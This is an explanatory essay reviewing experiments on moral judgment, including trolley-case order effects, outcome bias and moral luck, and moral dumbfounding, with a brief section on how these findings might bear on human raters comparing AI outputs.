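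Familiarity with the cases did not reduce the order effect either. Of the philosophers, 77% said they already knew the trolley problem and the doctrine of double effect, 40% said they had held a stable opinion about them before the experiment, and 20% claimed expertise, but none of these groups had a smaller order effect than the remaining philosophers. Among professors specializing in ethics, 26% rated the two cases the same when Switch came first and 56% when it came second, a larger shift than among everyone else (42% to 52%). The difference between these shifts could be due to chance (p = 0.06). The groups were too small for the experiment to detect a small advantage from expertise, but the results make a large one unlikely.

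The participants also judged a version of the disease problem and a similar problem about a nuclear accident. Among philosophers, 79% chose the gamble when the first of these problems described deaths, and 32% when it described people saved. Among the other academics, the figures were 83% and 43%. Philosophers who knew about framing effects were no less susceptible to them.

These results also suggest that wording affects answers not only because readers take "200 people will be saved" to mean "at least 200". If that were the whole explanation, the wording should have influenced both problems in the same way, because the sentence means the same in each. But answers to the second problem moved toward those people gave to the opposite wording. Philosophers who know these experiments presumably also know that the numbers are meant to be exact. Schwitzgebel and Cushman acknowledge that some other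 reading might still make both effects reasonable.

However, the effect on the doctrine of double effect did not replicate. This time 59% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine after seeing Switch first and 62% after seeing Switch second. The confidence interval for the difference excludes a shift of 16 points in the original direction. Conditions differed from those in 2012 in that half the participants had to stop and reflect, half saw a trapdoor instead of a push, and the disease problems came before the question. Only 66 philosophers unfamiliar with the earlier research answered under conditions close to the original ones, which is too few for a direct comparison. Even so, the evidence that order changes philosophers' principles is now much weaker than the evidence that it changes their verdicts on cases. The reply to Horne and Livengood has therefore also lost its best evidence.

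Some evidence suggested that the cases participants read influenced the principles they endorsed. Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked whether harming one person to help several is better or worse when done face to face than when done impersonally. Among philosophers, 32% of those who had read about the trapdoor said face to face was better, compared with 22% of those who had read about the push. Other academics were more likely to endorse the doctrine of double effect after reading about the push (60%) than after reading about the trapdoor (50%), though the doctrine treats the two cases alike.

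### What the critics say

The philosopher Regina Rini finds it strange that experts show order effects. If someone asked Peter Singer, who has written about global poverty for decades, whether we must help distant strangers, he would remember the answer he always gives rather than work one out, and the previous question could not change it. Rini suspects that the philosophers whose answers changed with the order had never settled on a view of these cases, or knew that their intuitions about them varied. Such philosophers would be unlikely to base a theory on those intuitions, so the instability would do philosophy little harm.

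The 2015 questions about familiarity and stability tested this idea, and the philosophers who claimed a stable opinion did no better. Rini replies that people may be reluctant to describe their professional opinions as unstable, so the question may not have picked out the right group. To test the expertise defense properly, experimenters would need philosophers who rely on a particular intuition in their own work and believe it is reliable. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt that somebody like Judith Jarvis Thomson, who wrote some of the classic papers on the trolley problem, would change her verdict with the order of the cases. They have found no evidence of a level of expertise at which the effect disappears, but nobody has tested a large group of philosophers with Thomson's level of expertise.

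It is also unclear how often order matters outside experiments. Michael Otsuka, who has written on the trolley problem, suggested that philosophers might have reached different conclusions about one family of trolley cases if they had first considered those cases alongside Footbridge instead of Switch. In a preliminary look at published papers, Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no strong relationship between the order in which an author presents the cases and the author's conclusions.

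Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann later tested expert ethicists and laypeople on five well-known biases. The ethicists were susceptible to some of them but did slightly better than laypeople in some cases. This result is more favorable to experts than Schwitzgebel and Cushman's, but Horvath and Wiegmann conclude that it still does not support the expertise defense as philosophers usually present it. That defense requires experts to be largely immune to such biases.

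### Judging one act or two

In the experiments so far, people judged one case after another. Judging two cases side by side also changes the verdicts. Barak-Corren and colleagues (2016) had participants consider Switch and Footbridge together. The participants tended to treat the two cases alike, and so gave up the doctrine of double effect. They either approved of both acts because more people survive or rejected both because one should not act to kill.

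Procedure invariance is the principle that equivalent ways of asking for a judgment should produce the same ranking of the options. A person who prefers tea to coffee when choosing between them should also give tea the higher score and be willing to pay more for it. Consumers are known to violate this principle, and *Moral preference reversals* reports violations in moral judgment across six studies with 719 participants. An earlier conference poster on the project, *Violations of Procedure Invariance in Moral Judgments of Sacrificial Dilemmas* (Landy, Lemli and colleagues, 2023), gives detailed figures.

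In the first study, 305 online participants rated acts from six pairs of stories. In each pair, one act killed a person directly and gruesomely but saved 100 others, while the other killed a person indirectly and saved only 5. Participants who saw only one kind of act rated the direct killings worse, at an average of 0.13 versus 1.32 for the indirect ones (higher numbers mean more morally right). Participants who saw both acts of a pair on the same page rated the direct killings 0.59 and the indirect ones 0.50.

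Landy and colleagues call this a reversal, but it would be more accurate to say that a clear preference for the indirect killings disappeared. The change between the two conditions is statistically significant (p = 0.010), but the gap of 0.09 in the second condition is tiny compared with the standard deviation of about 2.9. A likely reason for the change is that the number of lives saved means little without a comparison, whereas a gruesome killing is shocking by itself. Saving 100 people and saving 5 both sound like good reasons to act, and the difference between them is obvious when people see them together.

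Separate groups might also use the rating scale differently. A "1" from people who have read only about gruesome killings might not mean the same as a "1" from people who have read only about indirect ones. *Moral preference reversals* reports the same result in a within-subject version of the study, which makes it harder to attribute the whole effect to differences between groups.

### Choosing, rating and filling in a number

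The poster also compares ways of asking about both acts. In a choice task, participants said which act was more morally right. In a rating task, they scored each act. In a matching task, they filled in a missing number of lives saved to make the two acts equally right. Suppose a participant answers that killing one person directly would have to save 40 people to be as right as killing one indirectly to save 5. Her answer implies that killing directly to save 100 is the better act, since 100 is more than 40.

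Participants favored the direct killing in 60% of the pairs when they chose, and their answers implied the same preference in 92% of the pairs when they did the matching task, which meant filling in the number. When rating was compared with matching, the figures were 53% for rating and 93% for matching. Landy and colleagues then brought 134 undergraduates to the lab twice, about two weeks apart. Each student did the matching task in one session and either chose or rated in the other. Their answers favored the direct killing in 86% of the pairs for matching and 53% for the other two tasks combined. Students who said they trusted their intuitions were somewhat more likely to reverse themselves (a correlation of 0.24).

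Matching makes people think in numbers, which probably gives the number of lives more weight. It also requires them to name a number that would be enough. A participant who thinks a gruesome killing is wrong no matter how many people it saves cannot answer accurately, and any figure she writes down will probably make her look more willing to trade lives than she is. Part of the gap may therefore come from the task misrepresenting her view rather than from her holding two views.

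Choosing and rating gave almost identical results. In the last study, participants favored the direct killing in 54% of pairs when choosing and 52% when rating (p = 0.79). Verdicts did depend on whether people saw one act or both, and on whether they had to give a number of lives.

Lemli and Landy (2025), in *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, found similar effects in a less extreme setting. Their 500 participants compared pairs of treatments in which one was more effective and the other gave patients a better quality of life. Participants gave effectiveness more priority in matching than in choosing or rating, and more when they saw the treatments together than when they saw them one after the other.

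Earlier work on legal penalties found a similar effect. In *Predictably Incoherent Judgments*, Sunstein, Kahneman, Schkade and Ritov (2002) asked people to set punitive damages for a case of physical injury and a case of financial loss. People who judged one case at a time awarded more for the financial loss, while people who compared the two awarded more for the injury. Their explanation is that people who see a single case judge it against others of the same kind. A serious fraud stands out among frauds, and people ask whether it is worse than hurting somebody only when they compare across categories.

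Sunstein and his colleagues think that judges who saw their separate verdicts together would reject the pattern. That is a reason to trust the comparison more, since it uses more information. But comparison also favors whatever is easy to compare, such as the number of lives, and may distract judges from things that matter but can't be counted.

### Choosing between two AI outputs

Raters who make preference comparisons judge two outputs side by side, while other raters score one output at a time. None of these experiments used AI outputs, and most were about killing people, so they are only a rough guide to what raters do. They suggest that asking raters to score both outputs instead of choosing one would change little, as long as both stay on the screen. Showing them one at a time could change more. A rater who sees two answers together can easily tell which is longer or lists more facts,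 and may give this more weight than she would if she read either alone. A cruel remark might bother her more in an answer she reads alone. Users of the finished system usually get one answer at a time, so they may object to things that raters accepted.

Choosing between two options also does not show whether the person finds either one acceptable. When Barak-Corren and colleagues required people to choose between two harmful acts, participants preferred the one that saved more lives, even though they found it more aversive. A rater who thinks that both outputs are wrong still has to pick one, and unless the form lets her say that both are wrong, her answer will look the same as that of a rater who liked one of them.

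Comparisons may be less vulnerable to order effects than separate scores. If raters behave like the participants in Göttingen, an appalling output early in the day will make them harsher on similar outputs that follow, but a harmless one will not make them more lenient. When raters score outputs separately, this harshness directly affects the scores. In a comparison, both outputs follow the same earlier material, so if the rater becomes equally harsh on both, her choice between them stays the same. It changes only if one resembles the appalling output more than the other.

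## How outcomes and hindsight change the verdict

Verdicts on an act also depend on how it turned out. In an example from Kneer and Machery's *No luck for moral luck*, Sally and John both drive home after drinking too much. A child stumbles in front of Sally's car and dies, while John gets home without incident. Many people would blame Sally more.

They might do so because of outcome bias, judging the decision to drive by how it turned out, although neither driver could have known the result when setting off. Or they might show hindsight bias. Knowing that a child died, they might overestimate how likely an accident was and conclude that Sally took a greater risk than John. Hindsight bias can also cause outcome bias. But they might also believe on principle that a driver who kills a child deserves more blame than one who could have but didn't. Philosophers discuss this belief under the name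 of moral luck, the apparent difference in blame between two people who acted alike and differ only in results they did not control. The belief conflicts with a principle often traced to Kant, that people are responsible only for what they control.

That belief may be correct, so researchers who want to find an error have to show either that people blame Sally more even when they don't hold the belief, or that people misjudge the risk.

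### Hindsight bias

Baruch Fischhoff reported the classic experiments on hindsight in 1975. He gave people an account of the 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, told different groups different endings, and asked how probable each ending had been. People gave a higher probability to the ending they had been told, even when he asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it.

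Attempts to replicate this work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page on Fischhoff's paper in a public atlas of replications, lists two failures and one success. Seda and colleagues failed to replicate the original experiment in 2025 and concluded that it has low replicability. Chen and colleagues succeeded in 2021 with 890 participants. According to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, they also used 608 participants to replicate a related 1977 experiment by Slovic and Fischhoff, with an average d of 0.40. These results give more reason to doubt Fischhoff's original experiment than hindsight bias itself, which also appears in the experiments on moral cases below.

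Hindsight matters for moral judgment because blame for accidents depends on risk. Under the Model Penal Code, an influential template for American criminal law, people are negligent if they should have been aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk. This depends on how a reasonable person would have seen the risk at the time. Anyone who overestimates in hindsight how likely an accident was will tend to overestimate how negligent the person was.

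### A good decision with a bad result

*Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) reports five studies in which undergraduates judged medical decisions and gambles after learning how they had turned out. The students understood that they had all the relevant information the decision maker had. In one case, a painful heart condition has forced a 55-year-old man to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of people who have the operation die from it. Depending on the version, either the man or his physician decides to go ahead, and the operation succeeds or fails.

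Judged on life expectancy alone, having the operation is a good decision. Without it, the man can expect to live another 10 years. If 92% of patients survive the operation and can then expect another 15 years, the average is 13.8 years. About eight of every hundred people who make this good decision will die from the operation.

In the first study, 20 students rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct, with the opposite decision inexcusable). They rated the same decision higher when the operation succeeded, with a d of 0.21 to 0.53, although they said results should not affect their ratings. Some gave both versions the same rating because they remembered their first answer.

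Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated this study with 692 people recruited online. They preregistered their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting any data. Each person read only one version and had to answer questions about it correctly, including one about the 8% risk, before rating the decision. The effect was large by the standards of this field, with d between 0.77 and 1.1. These values are not directly comparable with the original figure, because the original students judged both versions.

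After the rating, Aiyer and colleagues asked participants whether people should take the outcome into account when they evaluate such decisions. Among those who said no, the effect was still d = 0.64. The confidence interval runs from 0.21 to 1.08, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger, and the width of the interval suggests that this group contained fewer than a hundred people. But a belief in moral luck cannot explain the effect in this group. Participants rated the quality of a decision, which is not quite the same as blaming somebody for it, though a scale that ends in "inexcusable" comes close.

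### Judging the lucky and the unlucky together

Kneer and Machery tested whether people believe that luck should affect blame. In their main story, Anna fills a bath, tells her two-year-old son to stand beside it and goes to answer the phone. When she returns five minutes later, he is dead in the water. Beth does the same, but her son is still standing where she left him. In one experiment, 196 people each judged one of the mothers. In another, 95 people read both stories and rated both mothers.

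| Question | Effect of the outcome, separate groups (d) | Effect of the outcome, same people judging both (d) | Rated both mothers the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong was it? | 0.44 | 0.16 | 89% |
| How blameworthy was she? | 0.39 | 0.24 | 87% |
| How permissible was it? | 0.26 | 0.06 | 96% |
| How much punishment does she deserve? | 0.79 | 0.47 | 64% |

People who read only about Anna blamed her more than others blamed Beth. But most people who read about both blamed them equally, and the 13% who did not accounted for the remaining effect on blame. A second story, about a toymaker who uses a new paint without testing it for lead, gave similar results. Of 320 people who compared a toymaker whose puppets killed three children with one whose paint turned out to be safe, 83% blamed them equally and 55% assigned them equal punishment.

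Some of these people may have matched their answers just to look consistent. But Kneer and Machery also asked another 121 people, without showing them any cases first, whether in principle two people who do the same thing in the same frame of mind deserve the same verdict when their results differ only by chance. About three-quarters agreed that the two are equally blameworthy, and just over half agreed that they deserve equal punishment. So most people seem to hold the view they express when they compare the cases.

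Kneer and Machery go too far when they conclude that people lack the conflicting intuitions philosophers had assumed, and that the philosophical puzzle of moral luck therefore does not arise. A survey cannot settle whether luck affects how blameworthy people really are, and a minority still blamed Anna more after reading both stories. But the result is useful for finding errors, because most participants agree that luck is irrelevant to blame and would reject the difference in blame that appears when separate groups each read one story. In everyday life people are like the separate groups, since they usually hear about the accident and not about everyone who did the same thing safely.

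Punishment is different, because a third to a half of participants knowingly punish the unlucky person more. In *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, Kneer and Skoczeń suggest that this is because punishment has practical purposes beyond moral assessment, such as deterrence. But deterrence doesn't obviously justify sparing the lucky, since a law meant to discourage drunk driving should apply to John as well as Sally.

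How much outcomes affect blame also depends on what people take "blame" to mean. In earlier experiments by the psychologist Fiery Cushman, blame depended on outcomes about as much as punishment did. Nobes, Panagiotaki and Martin (2023), in *Moral luck and the roles of outcome and negligence in moral judgments*, point out that Cushman asked how much blame the person deserved, while later studies asked how blameworthy the person was for the action. A reckless driver who hits nobody is blameworthy for driving recklessly, but there is no harm to blame him for. If participants understood the questions in these two ways, both sets of answers make sense.

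### From harm to blame

To find out why separate groups disagree, Kneer and Machery asked 566 people what Anna or Beth had known and how likely an accident had been. Those who read that the boy died on average put the probability of an accident at 59%, against 47% for those who read that he was safe. They also agreed more strongly that the mother should have believed an accident was likely (5.7 against 5.2 on a seven-point scale). But they did not think Anna had known or believed anything Beth had not. People seem to blame Anna more because they think she missed a danger she should have seen.

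Kneer and Skoczeń examined this explanation in ten preregistered experiments with 2,043 participants. Five used a story about Ms. Russel, a strawberry farmer whose workers live beside a river that flooded two years ago. She believes that there will be no flood this year and spends the money for flood protection on new kitchens for the workers. In one version the river stays low. In the other a sudden downpour floods the houses, and a worker and his two children die. The other five experiments repeated the tests with a driver who speeds through an intersection. On the explanation that Kneer and Skoczeń propose, the flood affects blame in steps:

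1. People who learn of the flood think it had been more likely (d = 0.66) and agree less that Ms. Russel had good reasons to expect no flood (d = 0.78).
2. They therefore agree more that she should have been aware of a substantial risk, which makes her negligent (d = 0.61).
3. Because they think her more negligent, they blame her more (d = 0.70).

The evidence for this order is a mediation analysis, a statistical method for estimating how much of one thing's effect on another runs through something in between. It compares people who agree about the risk and about Ms. Russel's negligence. If those who read about the flood still blame her more, the outcome has a direct effect on blame. In this experiment, this direct effect was not statistically significant. For punishment, about two-thirds of the outcome's effect remained, so people punished her more for the deaths themselves as well as for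 her supposed negligence.

The analysis has two weaknesses. First, Kneer and Skoczeń use "subjective probability" to label a question about whether Ms. Russel had good reasons. This is close to asking whether she was negligent, so we should expect the two answers to go together. Second, participants' actual probability estimates did not significantly account for the effect on blame. However, Kneer and Machery used plain percentages, and these explained nearly all of the outcome's effect on negligence.

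The other weakness is that the steps might happen in the opposite order. The psychologist Mark Alicke and his collaborators argue that people want to blame whoever caused harm, and then call that person negligent to justify the blame. Ratings collected from the same people in one sitting can hardly rule this out. A better test is to change what people believe about the risk and see whether they assign blame differently.

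### Three attempts to reduce the effect

Kneer and Skoczeń tried three ways to reduce the effect of the outcome. Some participants estimated the probability of a flood before learning whether one had happened, which might have kept their later estimates from drifting. Others read both possible endings and then learned which had happened. A third group read that an expert witness had put the chance of a flood that year at 5%. The table shows the effect of the outcome in the flood story, and the result of a test of whether each method reduced the effect on blame across both stories combined.

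| What participants read or did | Effect on blame (d) | Effect on punishment (d) | Reduction in blame effect, both stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ending only | 0.70 | 1.18 | |
| Estimated the probability first | 0.56 | 0.83 | Not significant (p = 0.34) |
| Read both possible endings | 0.48 | 0.44 | Significant (p = 0.009) |
| Read the expert's figure | 0.38 | 0.63 | Significant (p = 0.027) |

Making an estimate first helped little. Reading both endings helped more than it appears to in the table, because the single-ending group in that experiment showed a larger effect on blame than the group in the top row (0.94).

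Kneer and Skoczeń conclude that the expert's figure worked best. This holds for judgments of probability and negligence, which no longer differed significantly with the outcome, but it is less clear for blame. In the intersection story, reading both endings left no significant difference in blame, while the expert's figure only lowered the effect size from d = 0.52 to d = 0.40. They also write that reading both endings reduced every effect they measured, but in their own figures the reduction was not significant for recklessness, meaning whether the person knew of the risk (p = 0.54).

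More than half of the participants who read the expert's figure still put the probability of a flood above 5%, so the claim that the figure cancels hindsight bias is too strong. The remaining difference in negligence (d = 0.28) was not significant but may be real. Still, the effect on blame shrank when the experimenters changed the stated risk, which is stronger evidence that beliefs about risk influence blame than the mediation analysis provides.

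Warning people about hindsight bias may not protect them from it. Kneer and Skoczeń mention an experiment by Pohl and Hell in which explaining the bias to participants did not reduce it. Similarly, knowing about framing effects did not protect the philosophers in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment.

### When a bad result is evidence of carelessness

Outside experiments, the outcome is often evidence about the person being judged, although we have so far assumed that it isn't. Suppose 20% of drivers are careless and cause harm 10% of the time, while the rest are careful and cause harm 1% of the time. Out of 1,000 drivers, 20 of the 200 careless ones and 8 of the 800 careful ones cause harm. Learning that a driver caused harm should therefore raise the probability that she was careless from 20% to 71% (20 of 28). Learning that a driver caused no harm should lower it only to about 19% (180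 of 972).

This reasoning is correct when we know nothing about how the person drove, but it fails when the case already states how careful she was. If we know that a driver was careless, the probability of carelessness is 100% both before and after the accident. Sally's accident cannot be evidence that she was drunk, because we already knew that she and John had drunk the same amount.

In a story by Martin and Cushman, Cynthia drives through a large pile of leaves because her younger brother asks her to. When two children were hiding in the pile and died, 94% of participants wanted to punish her, with an average sentence of one to three years in prison. When the pile contained only sticks, 85% assigned no punishment. Martin and Cushman proposed that one mental process judges what people intended and believed, while another judges the harm they caused. Nobes and Martin, in *They Should Have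 Known Better*, suspected that readers were also making guesses about Cynthia. The story leaves out how fast she was driving and whether she should have expected children in the leaves, and many other vignettes omit this kind of information.

The 343 participants read versions of the story in which Cynthia was careful, negligent or reckless, along with the original version. Blame depended mostly on how careful she was. The children's deaths raised blame by only about 0.9 points on an 11-point scale, mainly by making people think she was more negligent. People blamed her about as much in the original version, which did not say how careful she was, as in the negligent version. This supports the idea that readers of the original story assumed she had been careless.

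Punishment followed a different pattern. When Cynthia was negligent or reckless, 4 of 84 participants wanted to jail her for at least a few weeks if she hit only sticks, compared with 71 of 89 if the children died. But 14 of 41 also did when the children died and the story had made clear that she was not negligent. Unless these participants disbelieved the story, they cannot have been treating the deaths as evidence of carelessness. Either they thought causing two deaths deserves prison in itself, or they made an error.

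The same issue complicates comparisons between cultures. Nobes and colleagues discuss a study by McNamara and others in which the Yasawan people of Fiji judged accidental harms more severely than failed attempts to do harm. McNamara's team inferred that Yasawans care more about results than intentions. But in one of the stories, a man at a crowded party trips and hits a seated guest in the face, with no mention of whether he was looking where he was going. Yasawans may simply judge clumsiness more harshly. The study did not measure how negligent people thought the man was, so it cannot show which explanation is right. Kneer and Skoczeń tested only people in the United States, and they call for tests in other populations.

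### When a bad result is evidence of risk

Even if a story states everything a person did, readers may not know how dangerous those actions were. Nobes and colleagues studied this with the case of Peter Garmess, who comes home early and hears noises upstairs, though he knows his family is away. In one version he goes up with a gun, sees a shadow and fires, hitting his daughter's boyfriend, who has a key. In another version the intruder is a burglar, who escapes unharmed. The experimenters also varied whether Garmess had a gun, a baseball bat or no weapon. When unarmed, he only calls out, and the startled boyfriend falls down the stairs and dies.

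When Garmess was armed, participants blamed him more if the boyfriend died than if the burglar escaped. When he was unarmed, they blamed him little, and not significantly more for one ending than the other. This counts against Alicke's view, because people who simply wanted to blame whoever caused a death should have blamed Garmess for it even when he was unarmed. But only about 80 people read the unarmed versions, and an earlier study by Alicke's group found a small effect in a similar case.

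Nobes and colleagues think that readers learned something from the outcome about what Garmess had done. Those who learned that the intruder was a burglar may never have considered that he could be anyone else. Those who learned that he was the boyfriend saw that Garmess should have called out first. This may well be right, but it does not make both verdicts correct. Garmess had no idea who was upstairs in either version, so firing at a shadow was equally negligent in both. If the explanation is right, the readers of the burglar version made the mistake by judging him too leniently.

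A similar argument applies to Anna and Beth. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that leaving a toddler beside a full bath for five minutes leads to a death 1% of the time or 10% of the time, so she estimates the risk at 5.5%, the average of the two. After learning that Anna's son died, she should raise her estimate to 9.2%, because a death is ten times as likely if the higher figure is true. After learning that Beth's son was safe, she should lower it only slightly, to 5.3%. Two reasonable readers who each know one story could therefore disagree about the risk. Kneer and Machery reply that negligence depends on how risky the act appeared at the time, not what we learn later. But if the reader learns from the death that baths are more dangerous than she thought, and parents ought to know this, she has good reason to judge both mothers more harshly.

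People may learn about the risk from the outcome, and this possibility weakens one of the main arguments that outcome effects are a bias. Kneer and Skoczeń reason that if groups who each see one ending estimate the risk differently, and people who see both endings give the same estimate for both, the separate groups have made an error. But a reader who sees both endings has the same evidence about both people, so she should give matching estimates even if she is learning from the outcome. The comparison alone cannot show whether the separate groups were biased or had learned different things.

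When the story states the risk, participants have less to learn about it from the outcome. The expert's 5% estimate reduced the effect of the flood on blame, as we would expect if uncertainty about the risk caused some of that effect, but a difference remained. The bypass operation is the clearest case, because Aiyer and colleagues made sure everybody knew the 8% figure and still found a large effect. An operation that kills 8% of patients will sometimes kill one whose physician overlooked nothing, and the story gives no sign that this patient was in more danger than most, though a participant might have thought that he was and that his physician should have noticed.

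## Verdicts that people cannot give reasons for

In the experiments so far, people changed their verdicts although nothing relevant had changed. People can also do the opposite, keeping a moral verdict after giving up every reason they had for it and admitting that they have none. Psychologists call this moral dumbfounding. They disagree about how common it is, mostly because they disagree about what counts as having a reason.

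### The interviews

The term comes from a study of 31 undergraduates at the University of Virginia, reported in *Moral dumbfounding* (Björklund, Haidt and Murphy, 2000). In its best-known story, Julie and Mark, adult siblings traveling together in France, decide to have sex. She is on the pill and he also uses a condom. They enjoy it but decide not to do it again, and keeping the secret makes them feel closer. The interviewer asked each student whether what the siblings did was OK.

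The researchers wrote the story to rule out the harms that people usually mention when they condemn incest. The interviewer argued against whatever reasons the student gave. According to *The curious tale of Julie and Mark* (Royzman, Kim and Leeman, 2015), his main reply was that nobody had been harmed and that an act is not wrong just because it is disgusting.

The students also did four other tasks, which the philosopher Stephen Butterfill describes in his lecture slides, *Moral Dumbfounding*. In one story, a woman who works in a pathology lab cooks and eats a piece of a donated corpse. Two tasks had nothing to do with right and wrong. In one, the interviewer dipped a sterilized cockroach in juice and asked the students to drink the juice. In the other, the interviewer offered them two dollars to sign a paper that sold their soul but stated that it was not legally binding. The last task,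 included for comparison, was the dilemma of whether Heinz should steal a drug to save his dying wife. The researchers expected people to reason about Heinz and to have more trouble defending their answers on the other tasks.

The share of students who said that what Julie and Mark did was OK rose from 20% at first to 32% by the end. Royzman and colleagues take this to imply that 68% were dumbfounded, but that figure is too high because it includes every student who still disapproved, including any who still had a reason. The original researchers also looked for more specific signs. Some students dropped their arguments or looked confused. Some made what the researchers called "unsupported declarations", such as "It's just wrong to do that!", and some said they could not explain their verdict. Students made the fewest of these declarations and admissions about Heinz, and significantly more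 about the siblings.

The study never appeared in a journal. Lund University's psychology department issued the report, and Haidt's website lists the study as an unpublished manuscript. The doctoral thesis *Moral Dumbfounding and Moral Judgement* (2018) notes that the study was for many years the only direct evidence of dumbfounding.

### What Haidt concluded

In 2001 Haidt used these interviews to support a general theory, the social intuitionist model. He summarizes it on his website, *Moral Psychology*, by comparing moral judgments to judgments of beauty. He says we make both quickly and intuitively, then make up reasons when somebody asks us to explain them. He thinks reasoning does change moral judgments, but mostly when people talk and argue with one another. When Sommers (2005) interviewed him, Haidt said that knowing that something is wrong and explaining why are "completely separate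 processes". He added that some students were flustered when they ran out of reasons, while others were "comfortably dumbfounded" and calmly said that they just knew it was wrong.

Haidt argues that if reasons had produced the students' verdicts, the students should have changed their minds once the interviewer refuted those reasons. Most did not, so he concludes that something else must have produced the verdicts, and he suggests a flash of revulsion.

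The argument has a gap, because a belief can outlast the reasons that produced it. Royzman and colleagues mention a 1980 experiment in which Anderson, Lepper and Ross gave people made-up cases suggesting that risk-taking makes someone a better or a worse firefighter. The experimenters then told them that the cases were worthless as evidence, but most of the belief that the cases had produced remained. In the same way, a student might disapprove of incest because she once learned that it damages families, and still disapprove after agreeing that it did no damage this time.

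A different experiment could be better evidence. Haidt and Björklund later wrote that they had repeated the interviews while distracting half of the students with an attention task, but they did not report this experiment in the 2000 manuscript. The distraction made dumbfounding more common but did not change the verdicts, as we would expect if people reach verdicts without reasoning and need to reason only to defend them. In his notes for the same lecture, *Moral Dumbfounding*, Butterfill says that McHugh and others have since found that distraction reduces reasoning in general, but that their results for the sibling story were inconclusive.

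### Whether people believed the story

Royzman and colleagues suspected that the students had never accepted the siblings' act as harmless. They gave the story to 24 other undergraduates, without asking for a verdict, and had them rate from 0 to 100 how believable parts of it were. These students found it easy to believe that Julie and Mark would keep the secret (an average of 83), but much harder to believe that the siblings' relationship would not suffer (25) or that nothing bad would come of it for them or those close to them (20).

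Next, they interviewed 28 students much as the original study had. Students who disapproved chose their reasons from a list of possible harms and could add their own. The interviewer then went through the precautions in the story and said it was "a given that no harm has occurred or will occur". None of the 21 students who disapproved changed their verdict. The average number of reasons they picked from the list fell from 2.0 to 0.3, and 15 of them at some point chose the statement that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong, which made them dumbfounded by the original study's standards.

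But all 21 then said they could not believe the act would have no bad consequences. The interviewer asked 17 of them why they had withdrawn reasons they apparently still believed. All 17 agreed that they should not have withdrawn them. Most said they had felt pressured, or had thought they were supposed to answer as if there were no harm.

Many had also given reasons that did not depend on the siblings coming to any harm. Some appealed to a rule against incest. Others said the act could have caused harm, which is true even if it caused none. Likewise, someone can blame a drunk driver for the risk he took even if nobody was hurt. The interviewer's statement still led most students to drop these reasons too, so the procedure seems to have measured what students were willing to say rather than what they believed.

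### Almost nobody left

In their last study, Royzman and colleagues tried to count the people who really had no reason. Over a semester, 53 students answered three surveys. In the first, 68% said that what Julie and Mark did was not OK. Four weeks later, the students answered questions designed to reveal two kinds of reason:

- whether they could believe that the act would not hurt the siblings' relationship and would have no other bad consequences
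- whether breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong only if someone is harmed, or wrong in itself

Only 14 students accepted that the act was harmless and also thought that breaking a norm is wrong only if it does harm. Ten of them did not condemn Julie and Mark, which was consistent with this principle. The researchers interviewed the four who did and pointed out the inconsistency. One student changed her verdict and another gave up the principle. A third said that he had only been reporting what society thinks. The fourth stuck to his verdict without resolving the conflict, and he was the only dumbfounded student of the 53 (1.9%).

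The 1.9% figure has received most of the attention, but the 10 students who approved are better evidence that reasons matter. Of the 14 students without a reason, 29% condemned the act, compared with 82% of the other 39. If reasons played no part in moral judgment, this difference would need another explanation.

People may expect an act to end badly because they already feel it is wrong. Royzman and colleagues accept this possibility, citing work by Gray, Schein and Ward which suggests that people automatically see harm in acts they consider wrong. They reply that someone who sincerely believes an act is harmful has a reason to condemn it, wherever the belief came from. That is a good reply to the claim that people have no reasons, but not to Haidt's claim that the reasons come afterward. Royzman and colleagues' data count somewhat against disgust as the source of the verdict, because students'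 disgust no longer significantly predicted their verdicts once the researchers controlled for whether the students believed the relationship would suffer.

### Risk as a reason

Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong proposed another explanation in 2019. Readers who accept that Julie and Mark came to no harm may still condemn them for taking a risk, because the siblings could not have known how things would turn out. This would also explain why hearing that no harm occurred changes so few verdicts.

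The first test, with 238 people, used a milder version of the story in which Julie and Mark are cousins. People who thought harm had been more likely also judged the act more wrong (a correlation of 0.64). A correlation cannot show which belief came first, so a later experiment with 636 people varied how much readers thought about the risk. Some read three ways the act could have caused harm, such as a pregnancy or the family finding out. Others read three irrelevant ways the story could have differed, such as the trip being to Switzerland. On a scale from 1 to 7, those who read about the risks rated the cousins' act 5.0 on average, and the others rated it 4.6 (d = 0.23). The effect was similar for the story of the woman who ate human flesh (d = 0.29).

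So thinking about risk makes people harsher. But the effect was small, and people who had not read about the risks still condemned both acts on average, though they may have thought of some risks themselves. The experimenters also did not challenge anyone's reasons, so the experiment cannot show that people who say they have no reason are thinking of risk. It does show that being unable to name a reason on the spot is weak evidence of not having one.

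### How the scoring rule changes the count

McHugh and colleagues have defended the existence of dumbfounding in a series of experiments. In their 2017 replication, they looked for two signs of it: people admitting that they had no reason, and people offering only declarations such as "it's just wrong" or "because it's incest". According to Butterfill, their first study found a clear difference between the sibling and cannibal stories and the cases of Heinz and the trolley. The evidence for it was weaker in their online studies, where he suspects participants may have rushed.

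Butterfill also criticizes Royzman and colleagues for leaving out the Heinz dilemma. The original prediction was that harmless taboos would dumbfound people more often than a dilemma involving harm would, so an estimate for the siblings alone cannot test it.

In *Reasons or rationalizations* (2020), McHugh, McGann and colleagues object mainly to how Royzman and colleagues decided who had a reason. Agreeing with a reason does not show that one's verdict was based on it. In their example, Pat doesn't want to go swimming because it is too much effort. When John adds that a surfing competition will make the beach crowded, Pat eagerly agrees, although he had already decided not to go. A student who says she cannot believe the siblings' relationship will survive might likewise not have based her verdict on that doubt.

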